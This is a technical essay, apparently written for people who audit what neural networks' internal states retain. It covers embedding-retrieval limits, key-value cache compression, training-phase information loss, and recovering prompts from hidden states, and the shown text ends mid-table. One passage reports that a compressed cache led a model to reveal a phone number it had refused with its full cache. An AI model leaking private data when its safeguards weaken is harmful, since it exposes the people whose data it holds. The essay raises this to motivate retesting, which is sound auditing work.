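
A system that returns the top two of four documents has six possible pairs to return. If each vector is a single number, the documents lie on a line. A positive query returns the two highest documents and a negative query returns the two lowest, so the system can never return the other four pairs. If each vector has two numbers, the documents are points in a plane, the query is a direction, and the score measures how far a document lies in that direction. All six pairs are then possible if three documents are at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the fourth is in the middle. A query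 that points at a corner returns that corner and the middle, and a query that points directly away from a corner returns the other two corners. But if the documents are at the corners of a square, no query returns two opposite corners, because the two opposite pairs always have the same total score.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, connected this geometry to a quantity called sign rank. Write down a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. If the vectors have d numbers each, the table of their dot products has rank at most d, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. The sign rank of the relevance table is the smallest rank of any table of numbers with the same signs. Weller and colleagues prove that

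sign rank − 1 ≤ d* ≤ sign rank,

where d* is the smallest number of dimensions that lets every query rank its relevant documents above all others. The upper limit holds because a table with the right signs already gives relevant documents positive scores and the others negative ones. For the lower limit, suppose that some vectors rank everything correctly. Each query then has a cut-off that separates its relevant documents from the rest. Subtracting that cut-off from the query's row gives the right signs and raises the rank by at most one. Since some tables have arbitrarily high sign rank, there is a relevance table that defeats any fixed number of dimensions, however the developer trains the model.

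The same inequality applies to linear probes. If the table's columns are inputs and its rows are yes-or-no properties, a probe's learned weights correspond to the query vector and its decision threshold to the cut-off. A state of d numbers can support accurate linear probes for every property in a list only if the sign rank of the table is at most d + 1. A linear probe can fail even when the state determines the answer. If a state copies both the penny and the dime, its four values are the corners of a square, and the two values in which the coins match are opposite corners, so a linear probe can't read from this state whether the coins match.

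### What LIMIT measured

Weller and colleagues tested how many documents vectors of a given dimension can handle in practice by adjusting the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, without an embedding model. For each dimension, they added documents until the adjusted vectors could no longer return every possible pair. They fitted a curve to these limits and extended it to the dimensions of real models, which gave about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. The measured cases were all small, so these figures depend on a long extrapolation.

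The LIMIT dataset tests real models. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 queries, each asking who likes one particular thing. Each query has two correct profiles, both from the same group of 46 people. That group contains 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly all of them.

Leading embedding models of 2025, with up to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100. When the search covered only the group of 46 profiles, the best model still put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two, and no model found them all in its top 20. Further training on similar examples hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries together, answered every query correctly. The text therefore contained the answers, and the embedding models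 lost them when they turned the text into vectors and scores.

It would be natural to conclude that the vectors have too few dimensions, but for pairs, four dimensions are enough in principle for any number of documents. Give document number t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). For a query whose correct documents are numbers a and b, consider the score

−(t − a)²(t − b)².

This score is zero at a and b and negative for every other document. Multiplying it out gives a dot product with the document's vector, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. With 46 documents and a query for documents 1 and 3, document 46 scores about 3.7 million below those two, but document 2 scores only 1 below them, so a small error in the vectors would change the result. To judge a state's capacity, an auditor therefore needs to know not only the number of dimensions but also how finely the network can set each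 value in the state and how finely the reader can distinguish those values.

Weller and colleagues' own results fit this reading. When they adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough to solve the 46-person version, while trained models with many more dimensions failed. They suggest that the models have other architectural weaknesses. They also acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover systems that are allowed to make some mistakes and can't predict which kinds of query will fail.

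BM25, a word-matching method from the 1990s, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. In effect, it gives each document a vector with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. But when the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version of LIMIT fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for a Qwen3 embedding model.

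### Several vectors per document

Another remedy is to keep a vector for every token. Such a system finds each query vector's highest dot product with any document vector, then averages these values. Researchers call this average the Chamfer score. These systems have long done well in benchmarks, but they also store more numbers than a single-vector system, so a single vector of the same total size might have done as well.

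*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) proves that a single vector can need far more numbers than a set of vectors to reproduce the scores themselves. The proof uses documents of m vectors with 2m numbers each, or 2m² numbers in total. Single vectors need at least (ε²m)^(c/ε) dimensions to approximate these documents' Chamfer scores to within ε, where c is a fixed positive constant. For a small enough ε, this minimum grows much faster than 2m² as m increases.

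A search engine, however, only needs to put documents in the right order, which is easier than getting their scores right. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) shows that single vectors of moderate size can rank Jayaram's documents correctly. It then constructs a different family of queries and documents for which ranking is also hard. Each query has m conditions, a document must meet all of them, and there are 4m² ways to meet each one. Single vectors need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, while multiple vectors need a total size that grows only as m⁶.

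Using several query vectors helps, for example, when a shopper wants something in black or navy, and in small or medium. In the simplest single-vector encoding, every acceptable attribute adds one point. A small black shirt gets two points, and so does a shirt that comes in both black and navy but only in extra large. With one query vector for colour and another for size, each vector adds only its best match, so the small black shirt still gets two points and the extra-large shirt gets one.

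Agarwal and colleagues turned this into ANDOR, a benchmark of 50,000 products. The cleanest comparison uses Jina Embeddings v4, a model that produces both kinds of output. After they trained the two outputs together on the task, the multi-vector output retrieved about twice as many of the correct products in its top two results as the single-vector output did, and 62% more in its top 100. Poor training is therefore a less likely explanation here than for LIMIT, where, as they note, later work closed much of the gap by training on the task. But only the proofs account for the difference in size between the two kinds of output. In this comparison, the single vector has 2,048 numbers, while the multi-vector output has 128 per token, or 12,800 for a 100-token description.

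If a property combines several conditions, an auditor has reason to read the activations of all tokens rather than average them into one vector first.

### The key-value cache

Transformers keep a separate record of every token they have read. Each attention head, one of many units that combine information from earlier tokens, computes a key vector and a value vector for each token. To process a later token, the head computes another vector, the attention query, and takes its dot product with every stored key. It converts these dot products into positive weights that add up to one, then outputs the weighted average of the values. The stored keys and values, called the key-value cache, are the model's working memory of its context.

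The full cache grows with the text, so it has no fixed capacity, but it takes a lot of memory. *KVzip* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) calculates that the cache for 120,000 tokens takes up about 33 GB in Qwen2.5-14B, more than the 28 GB of the model's weights. Developers therefore compress the cache, usually by deleting entries. This creates a bottleneck after training that an auditor who studies only the training objective will miss.

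In query-aware compression, the system has the user's question before it shrinks the cache, so it can keep the entries relevant to that question. In query-agnostic compression, the system shrinks the cache before anyone asks a question, for instance because it will use the same contract to answer dozens of them. An auditor's question also usually comes after compression, so audits depend on how well query-agnostic compression works.

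Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, worked out the best that either kind can guarantee. They measure the average squared change in a head's output when the compressor keeps K entries, and they look for the method whose worst case is least bad, which is called the minimax approach. Entries differ in how they affect the output for the attention queries that will arrive. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of these effects along independent directions, from largest to smallest. If the compressor simply keeps K entries at random, weighted by how much each counts in attention, the error is at most of the order of

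(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / K.

A compressor designed for the expected attention queries can exactly preserve the K/3 directions with the largest variance. Its error is then of the order of the remaining variances divided by K, which can be far smaller than the error of a compressor designed without information about the queries.

Without access to the attention queries in advance, no compression method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than that of random sampling. Haverbeck and colleagues construct caches of 2K entries on which every query-agnostic method has an error of that order for some set of queries. Given that set in advance, a compressor can halve the same caches without any error. Similarly, someone who cuts a directory of unrelated phone numbers in half will discard numbers that some callers need, unless they know which half the callers will ask for.

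The result assumes that attention can be sharp enough to pick out a single entry, and it concerns worst cases, so a particular cache may be easier to compress. In the paper's own test, Qwen3-32B answered multiple-choice questions about very long texts. It was right 37.0% of the time with the full cache. With about 5% of the cache, it was right 34.3% of the time using random sampling and between 32.4% and 35.2% using three published methods. Each figure has a standard error of over four points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods.

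Measurements of real attention suggest that the worst case is plausible. Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026), in *RefineKV*, counted how many cache entries an attention query needs to cover 90% of its attention weight. The average was 17.6% of the cache, and using only those entries changed the output by about 10%. But different queries needed different entries, and together they needed 96.4% of the cache, so no small fixed set could meet every query's needs. Attention often goes to the most recent tokens, which could have inflated the total, but a large gap between the average and the total remained even with each query's latest 64 tokens left out. The 96.4% includes any entry that at least one query needs, so it doesn't measure how much harm deleting a rarely needed entry would do.

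Lian and colleagues respond by keeping every entry. Their system stores a short description of each group of entries and uses it to select which groups to read in full for each new attention query. This made text generation up to 1.66 times as fast, but it saves no memory. Methods that delete entries and methods that only skip them are both called cache compression, so an auditor should ask which kind a system uses.

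### What survives without the question

Kim and colleagues tested how well a compressed cache can be reused across questions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B passages with several questions each and compressed the cache with SnapKV, a widely used method that keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the last part of the text. Accuracy stayed high when they compressed the passage afresh for each question, but fell sharply when they reused the cache compressed for the first question to answer the others.

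Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, measured this dependence for six published methods. They ran each method on three language models, three types of task and four levels of compression, with and without access to the question. They compared the methods with three trivial rules: delete entries at random, keep the entries with the shortest keys, or keep the beginning and the most recent part of the text. The table gives each method's average lead over the best trivial rule, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

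| Method | Basis for keeping an entry | Lead without the question | Lead with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDiff | Its key points away from the average key | +0.171 | +0.183 |
| TOVA | Attention from the last token | +0.095 | +0.198 |
| AdaKV | As SnapKV, with a budget that varies by head | −0.018 | +0.154 |
| ExpectedAttention | Estimated attention from future tokens | −0.051 | −0.027 |
| SnapKV | Attention from the last 64 tokens | −0.066 | +0.132 |

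SnapKV does well when the question is visible because the question then falls within the last 64 tokens. When the question is hidden, SnapKV does worse on average than the trivial rules. KeyDiff's formula doesn't use the question, and its lead hardly changes. Luo and colleagues suggest that methods lose more when their scoring rules depend more on the question, but they call this a hypothesis because six methods are too few to establish a law.

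KeyDiff's large lead is partly due to the test, which hides facts in repetitive filler. KeyDiff is good at detecting whatever differs from that filler. On natural text, its lead over the trivial rules shrank to between 0.02 and 0.09 on two models and disappeared on the third, and other methods matched it. The researchers also withdrew their ranking of the sixth method, H2O, after finding that the software it needs for computing attention lowered scores even without compression.

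A cache can still be compressed before the question is known, by assuming that the question will be about the text. Kim and colleagues' method, KVzip, appends an instruction to repeat the text, followed by the text itself, and records how much attention each stored entry receives while the model processes this copy. It then deletes the entries that received the least. Across 12 datasets, KVzip shrank the cache to between a third and a quarter of its size with negligible loss on most tasks, while the methods it was compared with lost accuracy after deleting only 10%. The extra computation is about twice what the model needs to first process the text, and is done once for each text.

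KVzip's results are consistent with the limit found by Haverbeck and colleagues, because that limit concerns the worst set of future questions and KVzip's assumption fits the questions in the benchmarks. The assumption becomes less useful when the cache has to be much smaller. Shi (2026), in *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing*, tested an improved version of KVzip on Qwen3-8B, which scores 96.5 out of 100 on a set of synthetic tasks with its full cache. The score fell to 58.6 with 5% of the cache and 31.5 with 3%. Shi attributes the drop to rereading the whole text, which spreads the few entries kept over prose that nobody will ask about. In his own method, the model writes questions that a reader might ask and answers them by quoting the text, then also rereads selected sentences. The compressor keeps the entries that receive attention during these steps. This method scored 82.1 with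 5% of the cache and 73.4 with 3%.

Shi argues that a cache compressed to 5% of its full size isn't too small. When he gave the compressor the question and its correct answer, the 5% cache scored 93.5, compared with 94.7 for the full cache on the same questions. But that cache only had to work for a question the compressor had already been given, so the test doesn't show that one 5% cache could work for every question about a text.

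Another of his experiments is more relevant to audits. The model listed the facts in a text, and the compressor kept the cache entries that received attention while the model reread the list. On tasks where the list included nearly all the facts the questions were about, the scores were around 95. On two tasks where it included about 15% of them, the scores were 0 and 6.5. If nobody expects an auditor's question, a heavily compressed cache may keep almost nothing that would help answer it.

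Compression can also change behaviour that an audit checks. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a text containing a person's phone number and asked for the number. The model refused with the full cache but gave the number with 40% of the cache. This is a single example, but it is reason enough to repeat safety tests on the compressed system.

### Listing a model's narrow points

An auditor can look for forced losses before training any probe.

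1. Follow the information from the input to the reading point, and note every narrow point on the way. Include steps outside the network, such as cutting off long inputs, compressing the cache, searching an index and summarising a conversation.
2. Work out the size of each narrow point in bits. For a vector, multiply the number of entries by their precision. For text, multiply the number of tokens by the logarithm, to base 2, of the vocabulary size.
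3. Work out how many bits the audited property takes up. A yes-or-no fact about the whole input needs at most 1 bit, while a yes-or-no fact about each of 5,000 messages can need up to 5,000.
4. Compare the two. A 200-token summary with a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 3,300 bits. If half of the 5,000 messages contain threats, in no predictable pattern, the summary can't record which ones do. If only 1% of them do, about 400 bits are enough on average, so the summary could record them, though nothing guarantees that it does.
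5. Check how later steps read each narrow point. If they use dot products, the number of dimensions and their precision matter as well as the number of bits. If a system deletes cache entries, find out whether it does so before or after it knows the question.

If the state at a narrow point is too small to serve every use, a new training objective won't help. Either the auditor has to read from an earlier point, or the developer has to enlarge the narrow one or keep an uncompressed copy of the state for audits.

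## Ask whether training removes information or only makes it hard to read

Even when a state has ample room for the audited property, a probe can fail to find it. Training may have removed the property, or the state may carry it in a form that the probe can't read. Two results about language models seem to contradict each other, but both can be true because they describe information at different levels of precision. Conklin and colleagues found that states lose information about the input as training goes on. A theorem from 2025 implies that a language model's state almost always identifies the exact text it came from.

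### The dispute over a compression phase

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed that deep networks come to optimise the information bottleneck as they train. They predicted a fitting phase, in which the state gains information about the target and I(Y;Z) rises, followed by a compression phase, in which the state loses information about the input that isn't needed to predict the target and I(X;Z) falls. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported both phases in small networks, and many researchers took compression to explain why networks work on new data.

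Saxe and co-authors (2019) replied that the compression could come from the choice of activation function, which a network applies to each number between layers. They also found that networks could do well on new data without compressing. Goldfeld and co-authors (2019) likewise concluded that compression isn't required. Schneider and Prabhushankar (2024), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, describe the debate as still open and cite later work that found compression consistently only in the output layer.

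Much of the dispute is about measurement. If a network adds no noise and gives every input in a finite collection a different state, I(X;Z) equals H(X), the whole uncertainty about the input. Training changes this value only if it gives two inputs exactly the same state. To get a number that changes, researchers have sorted activations into bins and treated all values in a bin as equal.

For example, suppose four equally likely inputs have the states 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, each a single number. With four bins of width 0.25, each state has its own bin, and the estimate is 2 bits. If training moves the states to 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, they occupy only two bins and the estimate falls to 1 bit, although someone who sees the exact numbers can still tell all four inputs apart. An activation function that squashes large values towards fixed limits tends to crowd states together like this, which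 helps explain why the choice of function mattered so much.

### Measuring compression in language models

Binning every number separately takes too much memory in a large language model. Conklin and colleagues instead use what they call a soft-entropy estimator, which works as follows:

1. Take the activation vector of each token at one layer and scale it to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
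2. Draw 100 reference directions at random.
3. Measure how closely the token's direction matches each reference direction, and convert the matches into 100 positive shares that add up to 1.
4. Average the shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of this average. Divide by the largest possible entropy, log 100, and average the results over layers.
5. Repeat the calculation for each group of tokens with the same label, such as all occurrences of one word. Average the groups' entropies, weighted by how common each group is, and subtract this from the overall entropy. The difference is the estimate of I(X;Z).

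Suppose there are only two reference directions and two equally common words. If every "cat" token has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and every "dog" token has the reverse, the average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each word's entropy is 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the shares are instead 0.6 and 0.4 for "cat" and the reverse for "dog", the estimate is only 0.03 bits. In both cases, anyone who sees the exact shares can tell the words apart every time. The estimate therefore depends on how far apart the two words' directions are, and it can fall without any two inputs becoming indistinguishable.

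The target Y here is all the text after the current token, not just the next token. Conklin and colleagues label each token by only a few neighbouring tokens on either side, because longer sequences rarely recur. They use 10,000 samples of web text to study OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers publish copies saved during training.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the state first gained information about the following text. As the loss levelled off, it began to lose information about the preceding text. During this second phase, it kept its information about the following text when labels were single tokens, but lost information about both when labels were three or four tokens long. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because the text before and after a given point comes from the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without the other.

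The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model oscillated after completing the fitting phase and drifted slowly away from the bound. The bound is the line where every bit kept about the input is also a bit about the target. But size isn't the only factor. In the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues point out that Pythia's training set was only about 7% as large as OLMo2's, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to start compressing.

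They also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks. They measured closeness to the bound by the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which equals 1 on the bound. This ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with the average benchmark score. Information about the target, I(Y;Z), had a correlation of 0.08 on its own, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Preference information was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. It measures how much information the state carries about whether raters preferred or rejected a response.

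Neither correlation shows that compression makes a model better. Models from the same family share data and training methods, so the 47 models amount to fewer than 47 independent cases. Conklin and colleagues also note that the preferred responses were often the more correct ones, so the preference measure may partly reflect how well a model recognises correct answers. The comparison of models before and after their final training stage is more directly useful to an auditor. In the Llama family, this stage increased preference information but hardly changed how much information the state held about the input overall, while the results for Gemma were mixed. A probe result from a base model may therefore not hold for the released version.

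The method has several limits that matter for an audit. Because no label is longer than four tokens, the curves don't track properties that depend on distant text, such as whether a message refers back to a threat made 300 tokens earlier. Averaging over layers can hide a property that one layer carries strongly, and scaling every vector to length 1 hides anything the model stores in the length. The bound, which comes from the data processing inequality, is also a simplification. The best trade-off that real text allows may lie below it, so a model that falls short of the line may already be as compressed as possible. Conklin and colleagues tried to compute the exact bound, but the calculation stopped converging for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens. They claim only to have compared models on the same data, not to have measured the true entropy of the states.

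### Late layers that keep the answer and lose the rest

A more direct way to look for loss is to reconstruct the input. Schneider and Prabhushankar froze copies of image classifiers throughout training and, for each copy, trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from one layer's activations. The reconstruction error stayed flat at first, then fell, then rose again even as the classifier became more accurate. The rise was clearest near the output and wasn't noticeable in layers close to the input.

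Schneider and Prabhushankar prove that these phases occur in a single-layer network, and the proof suggests a reason. Some photographs of shoes are clear and others are faint. Partway through training, a network might give the clear ones a 95% probability of showing a shoe and the faint ones 60%, so a decoder can tell from the output which kind of photograph the network received. By the end of training, the network gives both almost 100%, and the decoder can no longer easily tell them apart. The outputs may still differ slightly, for example 99.9% and 99.8%, and Schneider and Prabhushankar describe the information as lost or difficult to retrieve.

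They also took a network trained to classify small photographs, froze it at different stages of training, and trained a linear classifier on its activations to report whether red, green or blue was strongest in the picture. The classifier's accuracy peaked at roughly the stage where reconstruction was best, then declined with further training. If an auditor can't recover a property from the final model, an earlier copy may be worth trying.

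Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The information bottleneck as a principle underlying multi-area cortical representations during decision-making*, tracked colour information through a network with three areas. The network had to decide whether a checkerboard contained more red or more green squares, then choose the target of that colour. The red target was randomly placed on the left or the right, so the colour alone didn't predict the direction of the choice. Once the network had used the colour to find the direction, it needed only the direction.

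In the first area, a nonlinear probe recovered the colour 93.4% of the time and the direction 94.4%. In the third area, it recovered the direction 99.4% of the time and the colour only 51.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training had aligned the connections between the first two areas with the direction signal. These connections passed on the colour no better than they would a random signal, but the network did not actively suppress it.

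This result depended on there being few connections between areas. Without the biological constraints that Kleinman and colleagues imposed on most of their networks, having fewer connections made the colour harder to read but did not remove it entirely. The researchers had designed the network to explain recordings from monkeys doing the same task, and the journal eLife judged the evidence for a bottleneck in the monkeys' brains "not complete". The measurements on the artificial network are still good evidence that a late area can become almost useless for reading a property that an earlier area needed.

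### A theorem that rules out exact loss

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a language model almost surely gives different prompts different states at the last token. A function with this property is called injective. The theorem assumes that:

- the model is a decoder-only transformer, which reads text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length;
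- all its components are real-analytic functions, a strict kind of smoothness that excludes functions with corners;
- its initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian;
- training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a toy model has one weight θ, and its state is θ for one prompt and θ² for another. The two states are equal only if θ is exactly 0 or 1, and a θ drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either.

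In a transformer, the squared distance between two prompts' states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, which randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts first differ at some earlier token, for example, one attention head can be set to attend almost entirely to that token. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, random weights separate every pair with probability one. Training doesn't undo this, because a gradient step can't map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none.

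The theorem assumes smoothness, but ReLU, a function common in image classifiers, isn't smooth. It replaces every negative number with zero. If the toy model's state is θ for one prompt and 2θ for another, applying ReLU sends both states to zero whenever θ is negative, so exact collisions can easily occur. Schneider and Prabhushankar used ReLU in their classifiers, so the theorem doesn't contradict their evidence of loss.

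Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states, and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none. The searches covered a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but the second used prompts chosen because they were likely to collide.

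The theorem does not guarantee a minimum distance between states. In the toy model, θ = 1.001 gives two states that are about 0.001 apart. The closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was also 0.001 apart, while the closest in the last layer was 0.620 apart.

Real computers also store numbers with limited precision, which the theorem doesn't account for. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for only about 3,900 tokens, so some longer prompts must share a state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that a set of states stays distinct if each state moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two. In Llama's last layer, that smallest distance was 0.620, so rounding each of the 4,096 numbers per token to a grid finer than about 0.0097 can't make any of the tested prompts share a state.

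In his own tests on Llama and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. He warns that the guarantee may fail when developers clip updates or train in low precision, as many do.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that a small change to the proof extends the theorem from states to forecasts, so different prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities too. An ideal predictor would give identical forecasts for the walker's three middle positions, but a real transformer will almost surely give slightly different ones, and the differences may reveal something about the path. The training objective doesn't require these differences, but it cannot remove them exactly.

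### What it takes to recover the text

If every prompt has its own state, someone with the state could in principle find the prompt. SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, does this given the model's weights and the states at every token position of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and searches for the second in the same way, and so on. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, run through the small model GPT-2, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

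Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2 with 10-token prompts. For each position, their method adjusts a continuous vector until the model reproduces the known state, then looks for a real token close to that vector. The fastest setting recovered 35% of web prompts exactly. A slower one recovered 66.9%, and the most thorough, which took more steps and checked up to 10,000 candidates per position, recovered 97.5%. Most of the errors were on common function words, which have many close neighbours in the model's vocabulary. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was much faster. An auditor who ran only the fastest setting might have concluded that most of the text was missing, even though the states contained it.

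Recovering a prompt from the last token's state alone is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze a small language model and trained a decoder of similar size to rebuild up to 512 tokens from that state. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right. A new decoder got 33.5% right when the frozen model was instead an autoencoder, which Badger had trained to reproduce its input. The method can therefore recover a good deal of text when the state holds it in a form that is easy to decode.

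Badger reads this as a sign that next-token training produces poor memory, since predicting a token usually requires only a few earlier ones. But a model with random, untrained weights scored 4.7%, so training hadn't made the text any harder to recover. The text was already unreadable from the last state before training, and next-token training did little to reward making it readable.

Badger also distinguishes three senses of "invertible". A language model isn't invertible for arbitrary vectors, since many vectors correspond to no text. It is almost always invertible over a finite set of texts, because different texts produce different states. It is invertible in practice only if someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing, which Badger sets at about 24 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor. The theorem concerns whether states are distinct, and Badger's experiment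 concerns how much computing it takes to tell them apart, so the two results are compatible.

### Usable information

Xu and co-authors (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that takes the reader into account. The auditor first chooses a class of readers 𝒱, such as all linear probes. The usable information about Q in the state is

I_𝒱(Z→Q) = H_𝒱(Q) − H_𝒱(Q|Z).

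H_𝒱(Q) is the lowest average log loss that any reader in the class can reach without the state, and H_𝒱(Q|Z) is the lowest with it. Usable information is the first minus the second, which is the number of bits by which the state reduces the lowest achievable loss. If the class contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise from one layer to the next. If a state copies both the penny and the dime, and Q is whether they match, the state has 1 bit of mutual information with Q. But its usable information for linear probes is zero, because no linear probe can do better than a 50% forecast. If the next layer computes Q and stores it as a single number, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

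Kleinman and colleagues found that usable information about the colour fell from 0.79 bits in the first area of their three-area network to less than 0.01 bits in the third. They describe their measure as a lower bound on mutual information, so the third area may carry more information about the colour than their decoders could extract.

The precision of a reading can limit a reader as much as its form can. Suppose two prompts are equally likely and their states are 0.001 apart. With exact numbers, a reader can always tell which prompt it was, so the map from prompts to states loses nothing. Now suppose the reader sees each state through Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best it can do is pick the nearer state, and it's right with probability

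Φ(0.001 / (2 × 0.01)) = Φ(0.05) ≈ 52%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The usable information drops from 1 bit to about 0.002 bits. If the states were 0.620 apart, the same noise would make practically no difference. A reader could also average many independent noisy readings of the same state, but would need about 1,100 of them to be right 95% of the time.

In a real audit, the "noise" need not be random. A probe for the writer's age has to learn, from a limited number of labelled examples, to distinguish age's effect on the state from the effects of everything else that varies between texts. If age's effect is very small, the probe will miss it, even though the computer stores every number exactly.

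This resolves most of the conflict. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem shows that the state keeps everything for a reader with unlimited precision and computing power. Conklin and colleagues' estimator compares blurred directions, and at that resolution large language models lose information about recent tokens as they train. Neither result measures how much information about a particular Q an auditor's own probe could use.

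### What an auditor may claim

Because of the theorem, an auditor whose probe fails on a decoder-only language model has good reason not to conclude that the property is absent. If the text determines the answer to Q, and the state determines the text, then the state also determines the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that stored states deserve the same legal protection as prompts. Their case is strongest for systems that store the states at every position, since researchers have recovered short prompts in full from such states. Someone could in principle recover the text from the last token's state alone, but neither SIPIT nor Badger's decoder demonstrates a practical attack on long texts.

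An auditor can't conclude from the theorem that a model knows Q. A state that identifies a 600-digit number also determines its prime factors, but the model may have no way of finding them. If a person or program works out Q from a prompt recovered from the state, that person or program has supplied the knowledge.

The compression results suggest that a property the target doesn't need will often be easier to read from an early layer, or from a copy of the model saved earlier in training, than from the final layers. They don't show that any particular property has been lost, because total information about the input could fall through the loss of other things. Kleinman and colleagues provide stronger evidence of loss in their own network, because they tested for the property itself and a nonlinear probe recovered it with only near-chance accuracy.

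A developer who needs to remove a property can add noise to the state before releasing it. If the developer adds the Gaussian noise in the example above and releases only one copy, the 52% limit applies to every reader, however capable, because by the data processing inequality no further processing can recover the information the noise destroyed. The same noise would leave larger differences readable, so the developer has to measure how much the property changes the state and how much noise the intended use can tolerate.

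## Compare with what classifiers and image encoders keep

Before probing a model, an auditor can check what information similar networks have kept. Image networks are a good place to start because researchers have tested many of them for properties they weren't trained to predict. Some lose the angle of a photograph almost completely. Others were trained only to tell men from women, yet their internal states still help to identify the person in the picture. Much of the difference depends on whether training discouraged keeping the property and how far from the loss the state is read.

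### An encoder that training rewards for ignoring changes

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, a way to train an image encoder without labels. An encoder is a network whose state other programs will use. SimCLR is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise which inputs belong together. It works as follows:

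1. Take a batch of images (4,096 in the standard setting) and make two altered copies of each, using random crops, colour changes and blur.
2. Run each copy through the encoder to get a state Z of 2,048 numbers.
3. Pass Z through a projection head, a small network with one hidden layer, to get a second vector Z′, usually of 128 numbers.
4. Adjust the encoder and the head so that two copies of the same image get similar vectors Z′, and copies of different images get dissimilar ones.
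5. After training, throw the head away and use Z.

The loss for copy i, whose partner is copy j, is

−log [ exp(s(i,j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)/τ) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity of two vectors Z′, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum runs over every other copy in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. This is ordinary log loss, where the target Y is the other copy that comes from the same image.

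Suppose a batch contains two copies of each of two images, so each copy has one partner and two copies of the other image to be compared with. If τ = 0.5 and a copy's similarity is 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two, the loss is 0.49 bits. If Z′ also recorded the colour change, and this lowered the similarity between partners to 0.5, the loss would rise to 0.92 bits. No later layer can correct for this, because the loss compares the vectors directly. Training therefore pushes the head to drop whatever differs between the two copies of an image.

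The choice of alterations strongly affects what a network learns. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that the distribution of colours alone can tell images apart. They suspect that a network trained only on crops matches them by colour and learns little else. Strengthening the colour alterations raised SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, measured with a linear classifier on the frozen state. The same strengthening lowered the accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet's labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

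To find out what the head removes, Chen and colleagues trained small networks to identify, from either Z or Z′, which alteration an image had received. They added rotation, noise and the Sobel edge-detecting filter to the alterations used in training. Both vectors had 2,048 numbers in this test, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the differences in results.

| What the reader had to predict | Guessing | From Z, before the head | From Z′, after the head |
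|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
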